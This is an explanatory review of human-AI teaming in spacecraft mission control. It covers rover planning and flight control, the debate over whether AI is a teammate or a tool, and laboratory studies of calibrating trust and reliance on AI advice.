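# Human-AI teaming in mission control: AI as a collaborator or as a tool

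## How mission control works and where AI enters it

Mission control is the ground teams, procedures and software that plan, command and monitor a spacecraft. An operator is any scientist or engineer on those teams who plans, checks or sends commands. Some of their software now does work that used to take a specialist's judgement, such as arranging a rover's day, suggesting why a component has failed, drafting a driving route or proposing the shape of a part. Engineers use the term "human-autonomy teaming" when people and an autonomous system share tasks, adjust to each other and coordinate towards a common goal. Researchers disagree about whether mission control software can meet that description, or whether operators are better off treating all of it as tools. Judging this requires knowing what the work involves, and the daily planning of a Mars rover is a well-documented example.

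### A planning day for a Mars rover

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, gets its commands in batches. The team usually has at most one chance to send them each sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). Each batch has to cover everything the rover will do before the next uplink (the sending of commands, or the process that prepares them), except what the team leaves to onboard software.

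In *COCPIT*, a description of the mission's shared planning software, Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain that one group keeps an outline of the next three to five sols and passes the outline for the nearest sol to the shift that will turn it into an exact plan. The plan consists of activities, which are single units of work such as a drive or an image. For an image, it specifies the camera filter, the resolution, where on the rover to store the data and how long the activity should take.

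Planning starts when the rover's data arrive. *Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth* (Johnson, 2019) describes a 2019 rehearsal from the science lead's point of view, with a field team in the desert standing in for the rover. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) released the previous Martian day's data at 7:07 in the morning. At eight, about twenty people on shift, with many more scientists on the line, confirmed that the rover was healthy and learned how much data it could return before the next day's planning. Their outline called for a 360-degree panorama, but the camera operator reported that it would take four and a half hours and produce almost ten times the data the rover could send that day. The scientists settled for a smaller mosaic at lower resolution and used the time saved to add a target for another instrument.

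This kind of bargaining fills much of the day, and some operators specialise in it. For *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed the Perseverance operations rooms for five sols and saw certain operators mediate between geologists, who wanted to study particular places, and the robotics engineers who had to get the rover there safely. An earlier interview study by some of the same researchers, *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021), found that intent, meaning what operators want a plan to achieve rather than its exact commands and times, takes shape only gradually through these exchanges. This is a problem for developers of planning software who assume that scientists can state their intent in full at the outset.

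*My first day roving on Mars*, a blog post from August 2013, describes the engineers' checks on time, energy and safety. Its writer had just joined the team of Opportunity, an older, solar-powered rover. The team planned to drive the rover a couple of metres towards a rock. Opportunity had begun the sol with its battery at 80 percent, and the planners saw that even this short drive would drain it dangerously low. They gave the rover a morning "nap" to recharge in the sun, reworked the plan several times and finished 0.1 amp-hour above the required minimum. The rover planners, who plan drives and arm movements, used a 3D simulation, which showed that the rover would have to straddle a small rock that might strike its instrument arm. A scientist asked whether they could raise the arm, but the lead planner ruled that out as too risky. In the end they had the rover drive up to the rock, stop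 and take more pictures, giving up part of a sol's progress to get better evidence.

A plan goes through several stages of checking and approval before commands are sent to the spacecraft. On Perseverance, the planning software models energy use and data volume as people edit the plan, and warns them when two timing constraints conflict. Rover planners simulate the drive on terrain models built from images. When the edits are final, an operator with the right permissions locks the plan to prevent accidental changes after the last review. Engineers then turn the plan into command sequences, some of which software generates from the activity settings. They check these sequences against the flight rules, which for a rover are restrictions meant to prevent faults and unsafe behaviour.

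People, rather than software, also perform part of the chain. Opportunity's shift ended with a walk-through in which people around the room called out "check!" to confirm that the plan had their part right. The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover* (2015), a review of the sociologist Janet Vertesi's book about the Opportunity and Spirit teams, describes a planning meeting that ended with a poll on whether everyone was "happy" with the outcome. For Perseverance, the work from the start of planning to the final notes takes about six hours, according to NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*. During that time, the T-DOC, or tactical documentarian, records what the team decided and why for the next day's shift.

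The team then waits for data, which come back through orbiters that pass over the rover a few times a sol. Some of the data reach Earth too late to be useful. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied three campaigns of the Curiosity rover. They describe how, when the Martian and Earth days fall out of step, the end-of-day data arrive too late for the next plan. The team then has to schedule a "restricted" sol, in which the rover can't do anything that would make the awaited data useless, such as driving away from the place it has just photographed. Gaines and colleagues judged that this dependence on decisions from Earth perhaps reduced the mission's productivity more than anything else. They also found that the rover often had more time and energy available than the team could plan for, which is the practical argument for giving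 more of the work to software.

### The crewed flight control room

Flight controllers for a crewed spacecraft work from live data. NASA's *Artemis I Mission Control at a Glance*, written for the uncrewed first flight of the Orion capsule around the Moon, lists the consoles in the control room. Among the controllers, one officer watches the trajectory, another propulsion, another communications, and another cooling and life support. The flight director makes the real-time decisions and is responsible for every command and all troubleshooting. During a crewed flight such as Artemis II, one person, the capsule communicator, speaks to the astronauts on behalf of all the controllers (NASA, 2025).

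Months before launch, managers, controllers, crew and contractors debate what to do if a given thing goes wrong, and they record their agreements as flight rules. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) explains why they do this in advance: in an emergency there may be time only to respond, and confusion over who has authority can do as much damage as a wrong action. Before Apollo 11, controllers at first insisted on unbroken telemetry from the lunar module throughout its descent. After simulations, they settled for adequate data at each "go/no-go" point, where the team decides whether to commit to the next phase. By Keyser's count, the rules covered about 80 percent of the problems that arose in flight during Apollo. Controllers worked out the rest on the spot, using the reasoning they had practised when writing the rules. On Artemis II, a mission management team was responsible for deciding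 what to do in situations the rules didn't cover.

People in the two rooms would therefore have different amounts of time to check an AI system's output. Rover operators can spend hours on a proposed plan, and several people will examine it, while a flight controller may have a minute or less to decide whether a suggested diagnosis is right.

### Why signal delay forces delegation

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so operators cannot steer a rover in real time. By the time they saw a hazard in an image, the rover would already have reached it, and a command to stop would take just as long to arrive. There are also only a few communication windows each sol (Martian day). A rover must therefore stand still whenever something unexpected happens, unless its software can respond by itself.

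Perseverance already does some of this when it drives. Rover planners can give it a waypoint, a fixed point on the route, and the onboard navigation software computes the arcs and turns that lead there. The planners also draw zones on the map that the rover must stay inside or keep out of, because its terrain sensing cannot detect some hazards.

The further a spacecraft is from Earth, the more operators have to hand over to its onboard software. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues worked through an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. In one scenario, the camera resets halfway through mapping Triton during a brief flyby. Onboard software detects the interruption, confirms that the camera still works and reschedules the remaining pictures to cover as much ground as it can. Operators on such a mission would send ranked goals instead of a timed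 list of commands. Afterwards they would have to reconstruct what the software had decided and why, and look for anomalies (unexpected behaviour that someone must diagnose) that the software's own adjustments might have hidden.

In their interview study, Chan and colleagues point out that this is unusual among uses of automation. The driver of an autonomous car can take the wheel, a doctor can confirm or reject a computer's diagnosis, and a robot vacuum cleaner's mistakes do little harm. With a distant spacecraft, operators can't take over or check the computer's conclusions in the same way, and mistakes can do serious harm.

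### Four kinds of system

The relevant systems differ in what they give people and in whether they advise or act. Advice has no effect until a person accepts it, whereas a system that acts does so without anyone's approval.

Operators choose a rover's activities and set limits on them, and scheduling software computes when each should start, allowing for power, heating and the hours when the rover's computer sleeps. The same method can be used to advise operators or to control the rover directly. Perseverance's ground-based scheduler, Copilot, returns a schedule that operators can inspect and adjust. The Onboard Planner, which is search-based software, has run the rover's daily plan on Mars since October 2023. Deliz and colleagues, writing before it came into use, noted that people would have no opportunity to intervene in the final schedule before the rover carried it out.

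A diagnostic assistant compares spacecraft readings with known patterns of failure and gives a probable cause, sometimes with a repair procedure. A controller or astronaut then decides what to do. Onboard fault protection is related, but it takes action itself. In another of the Neptune scenarios, for example, software interrupts a camera observation during an engine burn because power use has risen unexpectedly.

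Generative models, the technology behind chatbots, advise by drafting routes or commands in the format that human planners use. In December 2025, according to R&D World, JPL engineers had Anthropic's Claude Code draft waypoints for two Perseverance drives and ran the routes through a simulation of the rover before sending them. The fourth kind, a design program, also advises. It proposes something that does not yet exist, such as a lighter bracket or a trajectory for a future mission, and engineers have months to analyse and test the proposal before they build anything.

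### Trust and reliance

How much checking each of these deserves is a question of trust, which researchers in this field define narrowly. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. A rover planner trusts software in this sense when they expect its drafted route to avoid soft sand and cannot go and look.

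Reliance is whether the person then follows the advice, and it does not always match trust. An operator who doubts a schedule may send it anyway because the uplink deadline is twenty minutes away. Still, Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. Few operators on a six-hour shift could retrace every step of a scheduler's search.

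Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, a team with calibrated trust might accept a scheduler's timings for routine images, having compared hundreds of them with what the rover did, but work through the timings by hand the first time the software schedules a new kind of drilling. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, as when a flight controller closes a valve because an assistant has diagnosed a leak, although a second gauge on the same console shows that only the sensor has failed. Under-reliance is the opposite error, as when rover planners discard sound routes and redraw them from scratch every sol, using time they could have spent on science. One bad result does not prove over-reliance, since an operator can reasonably follow a system that is right 99 times in 100 and will still sometimes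 get a bad result.

Operators need a track record to calibrate their trust in an AI system, and in spaceflight that record builds slowly. A rover's scheduler produces a result every sol that can be compared with its forecast, but a diagnostic assistant is tested only when faults occur. Faults are rare, and a newly designed part may not fly for years. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call the result a "trust gap": operators do not trust AI-based control software because it has had too little testing, and it gets few chances at testing because they do not trust it.

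None of this yet settles whether the software is a tool or a collaborator. Operators routinely check one another's work, so checking does not distinguish the two. The difference must lie in other ways they treat a colleague. When the panorama did not fit, the camera's operator told the scientists why and began building an alternative, and the scientists changed their request in response. With a tool, operators give an instruction, inspect the output and answer for the result. If the AI were a collaborator, they might tell it why they want a picture as well as when, let it object to the plan, and sometimes change their minds because of what it said.

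## The theoretical dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate

Theorists of teamwork have tried to define what a colleague does that a tool does not. Most of them work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, and take their examples from aircraft and military units. Their conditions for being a teammate also apply in a control room, where each operator depends on people whose work they could not do.

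### Four conditions for joint activity

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with teams of people. It defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and lists four requirements for everyone involved.

The Basic Compact is a shared commitment, often unspoken, to work towards common goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. People must give up their own short-term aims when the team's goal requires it, as the scientists in the 2019 rover rehearsal did when they settled for a smaller panorama. They must also say when they are dropping out. A flight controller whose display has frozen must tell the flight director at once, because the rest of the room will otherwise take silence to mean that the system is healthy.

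Participants must also be able to predict one another. A rover planner can start sketching a drive while the scientists are still discussing targets if they have learned from earlier shifts which changes tend to come late. Klein and colleagues note that organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for missing experience. The more a software system adapts to its operators, the harder it becomes for them to predict. For example, a scheduler that had learned one shift's preferences might surprise the next shift.

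The third condition, directability, means that participants can deliberately alter one another's actions as circumstances change. For software, Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", which are explicit limits that people can change without rewriting the code. Rover planners set similar limits when they draw zones on the map to keep Perseverance away from hazards. The condition is mutual, so operators must also be willing to change their plans because of what the software reports.

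Finally, common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share and that let them understand each other's brief messages. It erodes unless people maintain it. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a commander, unsure whether a staff member had noticed a change on the shared display, called to make sure. The Opportunity team's calls of "check!" had a similar purpose. A diagnostic assistant would lose common ground with a crew if they changed a valve's position and, ten minutes later, it was still basing its diagnosis on the old position without anyone realising.

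Klein and colleagues turned these conditions into ten engineering challenges. They argued that software should make its status and intentions obvious, because airline pilots often could not tell what their flight computers were doing or would do next. It should be able to negotiate goals, whereas planning programs typically took in a set of goals and returned a finished plan. It should also signal when it is in trouble. An autopilot can quietly compensate for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit, then leave an unprepared crew to take over. A spacecraft's cooling system could likewise compensate for a slow leak by running its pump harder. Alarms only partly solve this problem, because a fixed threshold tends to trip too early or too late.

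They judged that no automation then available or in prospect could enter fully into the Basic Compact. They allowed that agents might eventually be team members in the way "a young child or a novice" can be, with a literal-minded grasp of language and little ability to anticipate. That description of language ability fits today's language models much less well than it fitted the software of 2004. It is harder to call their view of the commitment required by the Compact outdated, because a system can improve at language and still have nothing to commit.

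Other theorists require less of a machine teammate. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that cooperation depends mainly on people being able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they need to. Engineers can build both abilities into a scheduler that has no commitments. Whether a machine can be a teammate therefore depends largely on whether the Basic Compact is a requirement for teamwork or just a description of how people work together.

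### The case against calling a machine a teammate

Unlike a person who joins a compact, a scheduler has nothing to lose, because it doesn't give up sleep to repeat a search or feel regret if the rover is lost. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made a related argument in 2007. They held that people would find robots untrustworthy and reject them from their teams because robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models (inner pictures of how things work, including what a colleague knows and needs). McCarthy (2023) opened an online debate among human factors researchers with *Tools or Teammates?*, in which he gave weak mental models and limited self-awareness as the sceptics' main reasons for doubt.

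A stake in the outcome has practical value because it helps prompt a tired controller to mention a faint, odd reading at the end of a shift without being asked. But engineers can write software to report such readings, and the reports will be just as useful without any concern behind them. The argument that a teammate needs a stake is strongest for situations the engineers did not foresee, in which a person who cares about the mission will look for a way to help, while a program may continue with its task.

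The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman puts more weight on responsibility. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are never liable or accountable, legally or morally, and expects this to remain true. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge, and the lunar module was not his partner. Shneiderman likewise considers the Mars rovers highly automated machines that people operate from a distance, "not teammates." He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned," because the newer term makes clear that somebody is responsible.

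In mission control, a person's word has value partly because they are responsible for it. When a flight director polls the room before an engine burn, each controller who says "go" will have to account for that answer. If the director counted a program's output as another "go", nobody would have to account for it unless a named controller adopted it as their own.

A machine that cannot be held responsible for its actions might still belong to the team. The flight director is responsible for every command, but the other controllers are still members, so membership cannot require equal responsibility. Critics would have to show that it requires some minimum level of responsibility, and handlers who count a search dog as part of their team reject that requirement.

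The critics' remaining premise is that people will expect the wrong things of a machine teammate. Shneiderman quotes Groom and Nass, who wrote, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates", because the word encourages people to treat a robot as they would a human colleague, and they are disappointed when it falls short. He also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people may misuse humanlike robots out of attachment to them, or wrongly expect them to take responsibility. In a control room, an operator might assume that a route-drafting program would have mentioned soft sand, because a human rover planner would have. This would be over-reliance, and one bad drive might then push the same operator into under-reliance.

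Shneiderman also argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do well. He describes a rescue robot whose designers had it send its operators written descriptions of what its camera was recording, when a photo or video would have given them more detail sooner. He prefers to think of such machines as "supertools" or "tele-bots", which extend what people can do and leave them in control.

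Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and divides control between people and machines by time frame. His examples include the Mars rovers, which steer around obstacles on their own while people on the ground choose destinations, deal with equipment failures and take up unexpected opportunities. Since then, the Onboard Planner has extended automation from steering through the next few metres to scheduling a whole sol's activities. This still fits his scheme, but operators now exercise their control less often and mostly in advance.

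### Defining a team by its work

Most defenders of the label "teammate" accept that machines have no inner commitment but deny that this matters. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, took this position in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military command and control. The report uses a standard definition of a team as a group whose members have different roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. An AI system can belong to such a group if it takes on a role, has some autonomy and works interdependently with the others. Armed forces have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals, so the committee saw no reason to require every member to be human. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people, search dogs and drones had interdependent roles in the response and did not have to search in the same way.

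This definition excludes the map and helmet a soldier relies on, because neither has capabilities that interlock with the soldier's own. It also excludes a group of people who report separately to a superior and receive separate orders. By this standard, the software that checks a rover plan for timing conflicts is a tool. The onboard scheduler is closer to being a teammate, because the operators' choices constrain what it can do and its results shape what they can plan next.

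Christopher Miller, one of the researchers in McCarthy's debate, found a weakness in defining teams by function. He pointed out that a lever is independent of the person using it and can be said to share their goal while playing a different role, but nobody calls it a teammate. He concluded that the word "teammate" becomes useful only as a machine's behaviour grows more complex and autonomous. This makes team membership a matter of degree, and the functional definition does not specify how much autonomy is enough.

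The word "responsibilities" also causes confusion. The National Academies committee writes that an AI teammate takes on "roles and responsibilities", meaning duties within the work, while Shneiderman uses responsibility to mean having to answer for the result. An AI scheduler can be responsible in the committee's sense for fitting an image into the afternoon's plan, while an operator remains responsible in Shneiderman's sense if the battery runs flat. The committee denies that teaming implies equal authority or responsibility and holds that a human should generally be in charge, so the two sides agree on who answers for a failed drive.

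Supporters of the analogy with animals partly acknowledge its limits. The analogy shows that a teammate need not be human or speak a human language. Whether methods for improving teams of people and dogs will also work with software remains unknown, and the committee lists this among the gaps in the research. The analogy may also create false expectations. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a rescuer who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when the machine is running a simple loop of observing, deciding and acting.

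The other main reply is that the label is useful to engineers even when it overstates what the machine can do. The National Academies conceded that current AI systems fell well short of a good teammate, but thought that naming the criteria would help people build systems that meet them. They describe an experiment in which two people and a program controlled a remotely piloted aircraft together. The program could exchange messages with the people in restricted language, but it failed to anticipate what information they needed, so they had to ask for it, which delayed the work. As they adopted the program's habits, coordination broke down across the whole team. Engineers who tested only whether the program did its own job could have missed the fault.

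Calling AI a tool has risks too. Michael Rayo, who designs systems for joint work between people and machines, argued in the same debate that the word hides how such systems affect people's thinking. Once a machine has interpreted data and presented a conclusion, the person who reads it no longer starts from the raw evidence. The National Academies likewise warn that people cannot independently judge an AI's recommendations, because its accuracy affects their own decisions. If they are right, a final human check is weaker than it appears, whether the AI is called a tool or a teammate.

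### Trust as more than following advice

The committee found "significant value" in treating people and AI as a team, but it did not assume that the team would perform well. It expected people and AI together to do no better than either alone unless people could understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. The last condition is hard to meet for spacecraft many light-minutes away.

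The National Academies committee adopted Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but criticised its own field because many studies record only whether people rely on a system or comply with it. This approach reduces trust to a series of separate decisions about advice, leaving out how trust develops over many encounters and how the surrounding organisation adapts and negotiates its goals. The committee wanted researchers to study directability in both directions and to measure cooperation, meaning the willingness to put the team's benefit ahead of an individual aim.

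A study of a rover scheduler along these lines would record how often operators sent its plan unchanged and what they did after a disagreement, for instance whether they entered more of their reasons into the software or began to work around it. The proposed measure can capture only the operators' side, however, because a scheduler has no individual benefit to sacrifice, which relates to the critics' point about having a stake in the outcome.

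Goals matter because people may distrust a system that is working properly. According to the committee, an AI that acts on more information than people have can lose their trust because its goals seem to differ from theirs. For example, an onboard scheduler might use the rover's current battery charge while the operators have only a forecast. If it dropped an observation they wanted, they might not learn why until a day later.

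The committee also cites work by Erin Chiou and John Lee that complicates the ideal of calibrated trust. If a person and a system tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, the person gains little by knowing when to defer to the system. Relying on a system that is worse than a person can also be sensible if it frees the person for more important work. A team might reasonably accept slightly inefficient schedules from a system for routine images so that its best planner can spend the shift on a difficult drive. A measure that counted only agreement with correct advice would classify this as over-reliance.

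A published review, *'Human-AI Teaming'*, challenges the committee over its admission that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". In the reviewer's example, soldiers must secure a position and pilots must destroy a target there, but both aims change if the enemy has already left. As well as sharing the new facts, each member has to recognise what they mean for the others. Rover teams face a milder version of this problem whenever a geologist's target lies away from a safe route.

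### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "teammate" for three different questions. The first is whether an AI system is a teammate, which depends on the definition. No system in mission control qualifies if a teammate must have a stake or be accountable, but several partly qualify if interdependent work is enough. Onboard software can have a great deal of autonomy but cannot discuss its choices with anyone during the sol, while a language model that drafts routes can discuss them at length but has no authority to send one.

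Whether people should be told that the system is a teammate is a separate, empirical question. Researchers have tested it since at least 1996, when Nass, Fogg and Moon reported an experiment with 56 people in *Can computers be teammates?* Even a true description can mislead operators if they hear "teammate" and infer abilities the system doesn't have. Stephen Gilbert, another participant in McCarthy's debate, thought that neither label helped much. He argued that people need an accurate picture of what the particular system can do for them and to them. He compared this to introducing an uncle who has had a stroke by explaining that he understands everything but sometimes can't find the words. For a rover team, the equivalent would be a plain list of the hazards that a route-drafting program does not check.

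Governments can also dictate what AI is called. As Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, an executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence"; NASA retitled a 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?*. In *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, Dinner (2026) described employees' concerns as senior officials rushed the change. The order renamed operators' software without giving them new information about when to rely on it.

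The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest about the remaining question, whether engineers should design AI to behave like a teammate. Shneiderman says that users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, but he objects to designers copying human beings. The National Academies also consider it misleading to give AI humanlike features. They want AI to copy the conduct of a good team member, such as offering relevant information before anyone asks. They cite NASA work that proposes three tenets for teaming with autonomous systems: two-way communication about goals and reasons, transparency about what the automation is doing and why, and interfaces that let operators shift tasks between themselves and the machine. Engineers could build all of this into a system that operators call a tool.

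*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a different word, "sidekick", for a system that both does work and helps others do theirs. The term comes from popular fiction, and the paper reports that the metaphor suggested new design ideas in aircraft maintenance and missile defence. But the metaphor cannot settle how much a sidekick should be able to do without permission.

### When there is no correct answer to trust

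Two conceptual papers from 2026 shift the argument from what to call the machine to the kind of decision involved. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the path with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left-hand path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but nothing in the exchange had tested whether distance was the right thing to ask about.

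Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible consequences are known, from "large-world" problems, in which even the goals may be unclear. Calibrated trust makes sense in small worlds because someone can establish whether the advice was right. In a large world there may be no way to establish this, and the AI's suggestions may change what the person wants. For a rover team, checking whether a planned drive exceeds the tilt limit is a small-world problem, while deciding whether to spend three more sols at an outcrop or move on is a large-world one. Chan and colleagues found that scientists' intent takes shape through discussion, which suggests that much of rover planning is large-world.

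Benk and Sokol also separate three levels at which AI might help: making a choice, selecting a way to choose, and working out what the decision is about. Following an AI's recommendation, which they class as delegation, is one way to choose, and adopting a rule in advance is another. Flight controllers already use rules to turn as many large-world problems as they can into small-world ones before launch. For problems the rules miss, Benk and Sokol would have the person and the AI work out together what they are uncertain about, which is more like working with a colleague than inspecting a tool's output. They offer no working system, though, and admit that people will still judge decisions by their outcomes.

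Webb and Hunt, writing about robots in dangerous settings such as search and rescue, keep trust central but argue that it need only be good enough for the task, and that the amount required can rise or fall during a mission. When trust falls short, a team can try to build it up or reduce the amount required by giving a person more control. People make the value judgements throughout. If a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help, it should ideally refer the choice to a human teammate.

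Before the uplink for a drive on Mars, operators would have to set the rover's level of autonomy and decide which surprises should make it stop and wait for them.

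## Laboratory experiments on matching trust to reliability

Operators have to decide when to follow an AI system's advice, whether they call the system a collaborator or a tool. Researchers study that decision in laboratories, mostly with tasks whose correct answers they know in advance, so they can check whether a person accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Nobody can check this for a choice such as whether to spend three more sols at an outcrop.

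### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure, how often a person follows the AI, can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI sorts 100 satellite images into those with vehicles and those without, and gets 84 right. Two operators each accept 84 of its answers and reverse the other 16. Because there are only two classes, reversing an answer corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right. The first operator picks which answers to reverse at random, while the second looks at the images and usually notices when the AI is wrong.

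| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 71 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 74 |
| Second operator | 80 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 92 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 84 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 84 |

Both operators have the same reliance rate, yet their results differ by 18 images. With 84 acceptances, the final score could be anything from 68 to 100. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general rule that the range of possible scores is widest when the share of advice people follow equals the AI's accuracy. Following 84 percent of the advice from a system that is right 84 percent of the time therefore reveals the least about a person's judgement, even though it may look like well-calibrated trust. The first operator also scored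 ten images lower than they would have by accepting everything.

Counting only the errors a person catches is no better, because someone who reversed every answer would catch all 16. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, therefore requires testers to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

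Many experimenters ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the two disagree and one of them is right. If the person was wrong and the AI right, the person can switch, which is correct reliance on the AI, or refuse, which is under-reliance. If the person was right and the AI wrong, they can keep their answer or switch, and switching is over-reliance. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

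Researchers turn these outcomes into two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas:

- Relative AI-reliance = switches to a correct AI answer ÷ all cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the second operator, working alone, would have classified 79 images correctly and disagreed with the AI on 35. The AI was right on 20 of those, and the operator switched to its answer on 16, so relative AI-reliance is 80 percent. The operator was right on the other 15 and kept their answer on 12, so the second ratio is also 80 percent. An operator who always switched would score 100 and 0 percent and finish with the AI's 84 correct images, while one who never switched would score 0 and 100 percent and finish with their own 79. An operator has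 to do reasonably well on both ratios to classify more images correctly than either the AI or the operator would alone.

Low scores can have different causes, which call for different remedies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The first operator in the example cannot make that distinction at all, so the best policy would be to accept everything, and the ten lost images come from reversing too much. A simple instruction could recover those. Avoiding the other 16 errors would take better evidence or more skill at judging it. The framework's benchmark is a rational person facing the same task, so mistakes that nobody could have spotted from the screen do not count against the operator.

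*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures trust calibration with a single number, the "trust calibration distance", which is the reward a team could have earned with the best decisions minus the reward it did earn. If each image is worth one point, the first operator's distance is 26 and the second's is 8. The distance is easy to compute afterwards, but it counts every lost point as misplaced trust. On one of the second operator's images, both the operator and the AI began with the wrong answer, so no shift of trust between them would have helped. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure, and they use reliance as a stand-in for trust.

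*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and cites evidence that trust ratings do not reveal this. Among studies that tried to improve reliance, for example by adding explanations, seven reported an improvement, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

### How trust moves during a task

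Trust can change within minutes, which a single questionnaire at the end of a session will miss. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had twelve people supervise a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could leave them unchanged or open them to see a visual image, a thermal image, technical data and the system's stated confidence. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking classifications took time away from that task.

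Each participant worked with what the researchers described as a different system on each of four days. The system was right 67 percent of the time in two sessions and 84 percent in the other two, and it used either terse, robotic language or a more natural style. Participants did not know the percentages. Every 45 seconds, the task paused while they moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings.

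Some people kept the slider consistently high or low, while others swung between the extremes during a single trial. The reliability setting never changed within a session, so changes in reliability cannot explain the large swings. These participants might have been reacting to the last answer or two, and so alternating between over-trust and distrust. The steady raters may have been no better calibrated, since their ratings could have been consistently too high or too low.

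Rindfuss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could infer trust without interrupting people. They recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and two kinds of brain signal, along with button clicks and background questionnaires. Their statistical model accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in trust ratings on trials not used to fit it, with a typical error of 13 percent of the scale. It was least accurate for people whose trust varied most. It was also less accurate when none of a person's data had been used to fit it, so a mission control team would need earlier recordings from each operator before it could use the model to monitor trust.

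The analysis was designed to predict ratings, so it does not establish whether people trusted the 84 percent system more than the 67 percent one. Even a perfect trust monitor would not measure calibration, because it could show that a flight controller trusts a diagnosis completely but not whether the diagnosis was right.

### Autonomy, rank and appearance

People catch more or fewer of the AI's errors depending on when they enter the decision. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) with 41 people, average age 24, who each supervised four simulated drones on a reconnaissance mission. The drones photographed people on the ground, and each photograph had to be labelled as friend, enemy or neutral.

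In the manual condition, participants chose the label unaided. In the "advice" condition, the software suggested a label and participants entered their own choice. In the "consent" condition, the software filled in the label and participants confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" condition, the software filed the label itself, and participants could correct it afterwards. Everyone flew one five-minute mission in each condition, knowing that the drones would be right about 90 percent of the time. In each mission the drones missed two targets and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two others.

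| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Stress score | People who chose a wrong convoy route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

Accuracy was higher, and workload and stress were lower, in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. The differences within each pair were not statistically significant. Advice alone therefore helped very little, because people still had to study each picture and enter a label. Consent and veto did about equally well on average, but participants left the most mislabelled targets uncorrected under veto. Nothing prompted them to check, and an answer that has already been entered is easy to overlook. The counts of wrong routes are too small to support firm conclusions.

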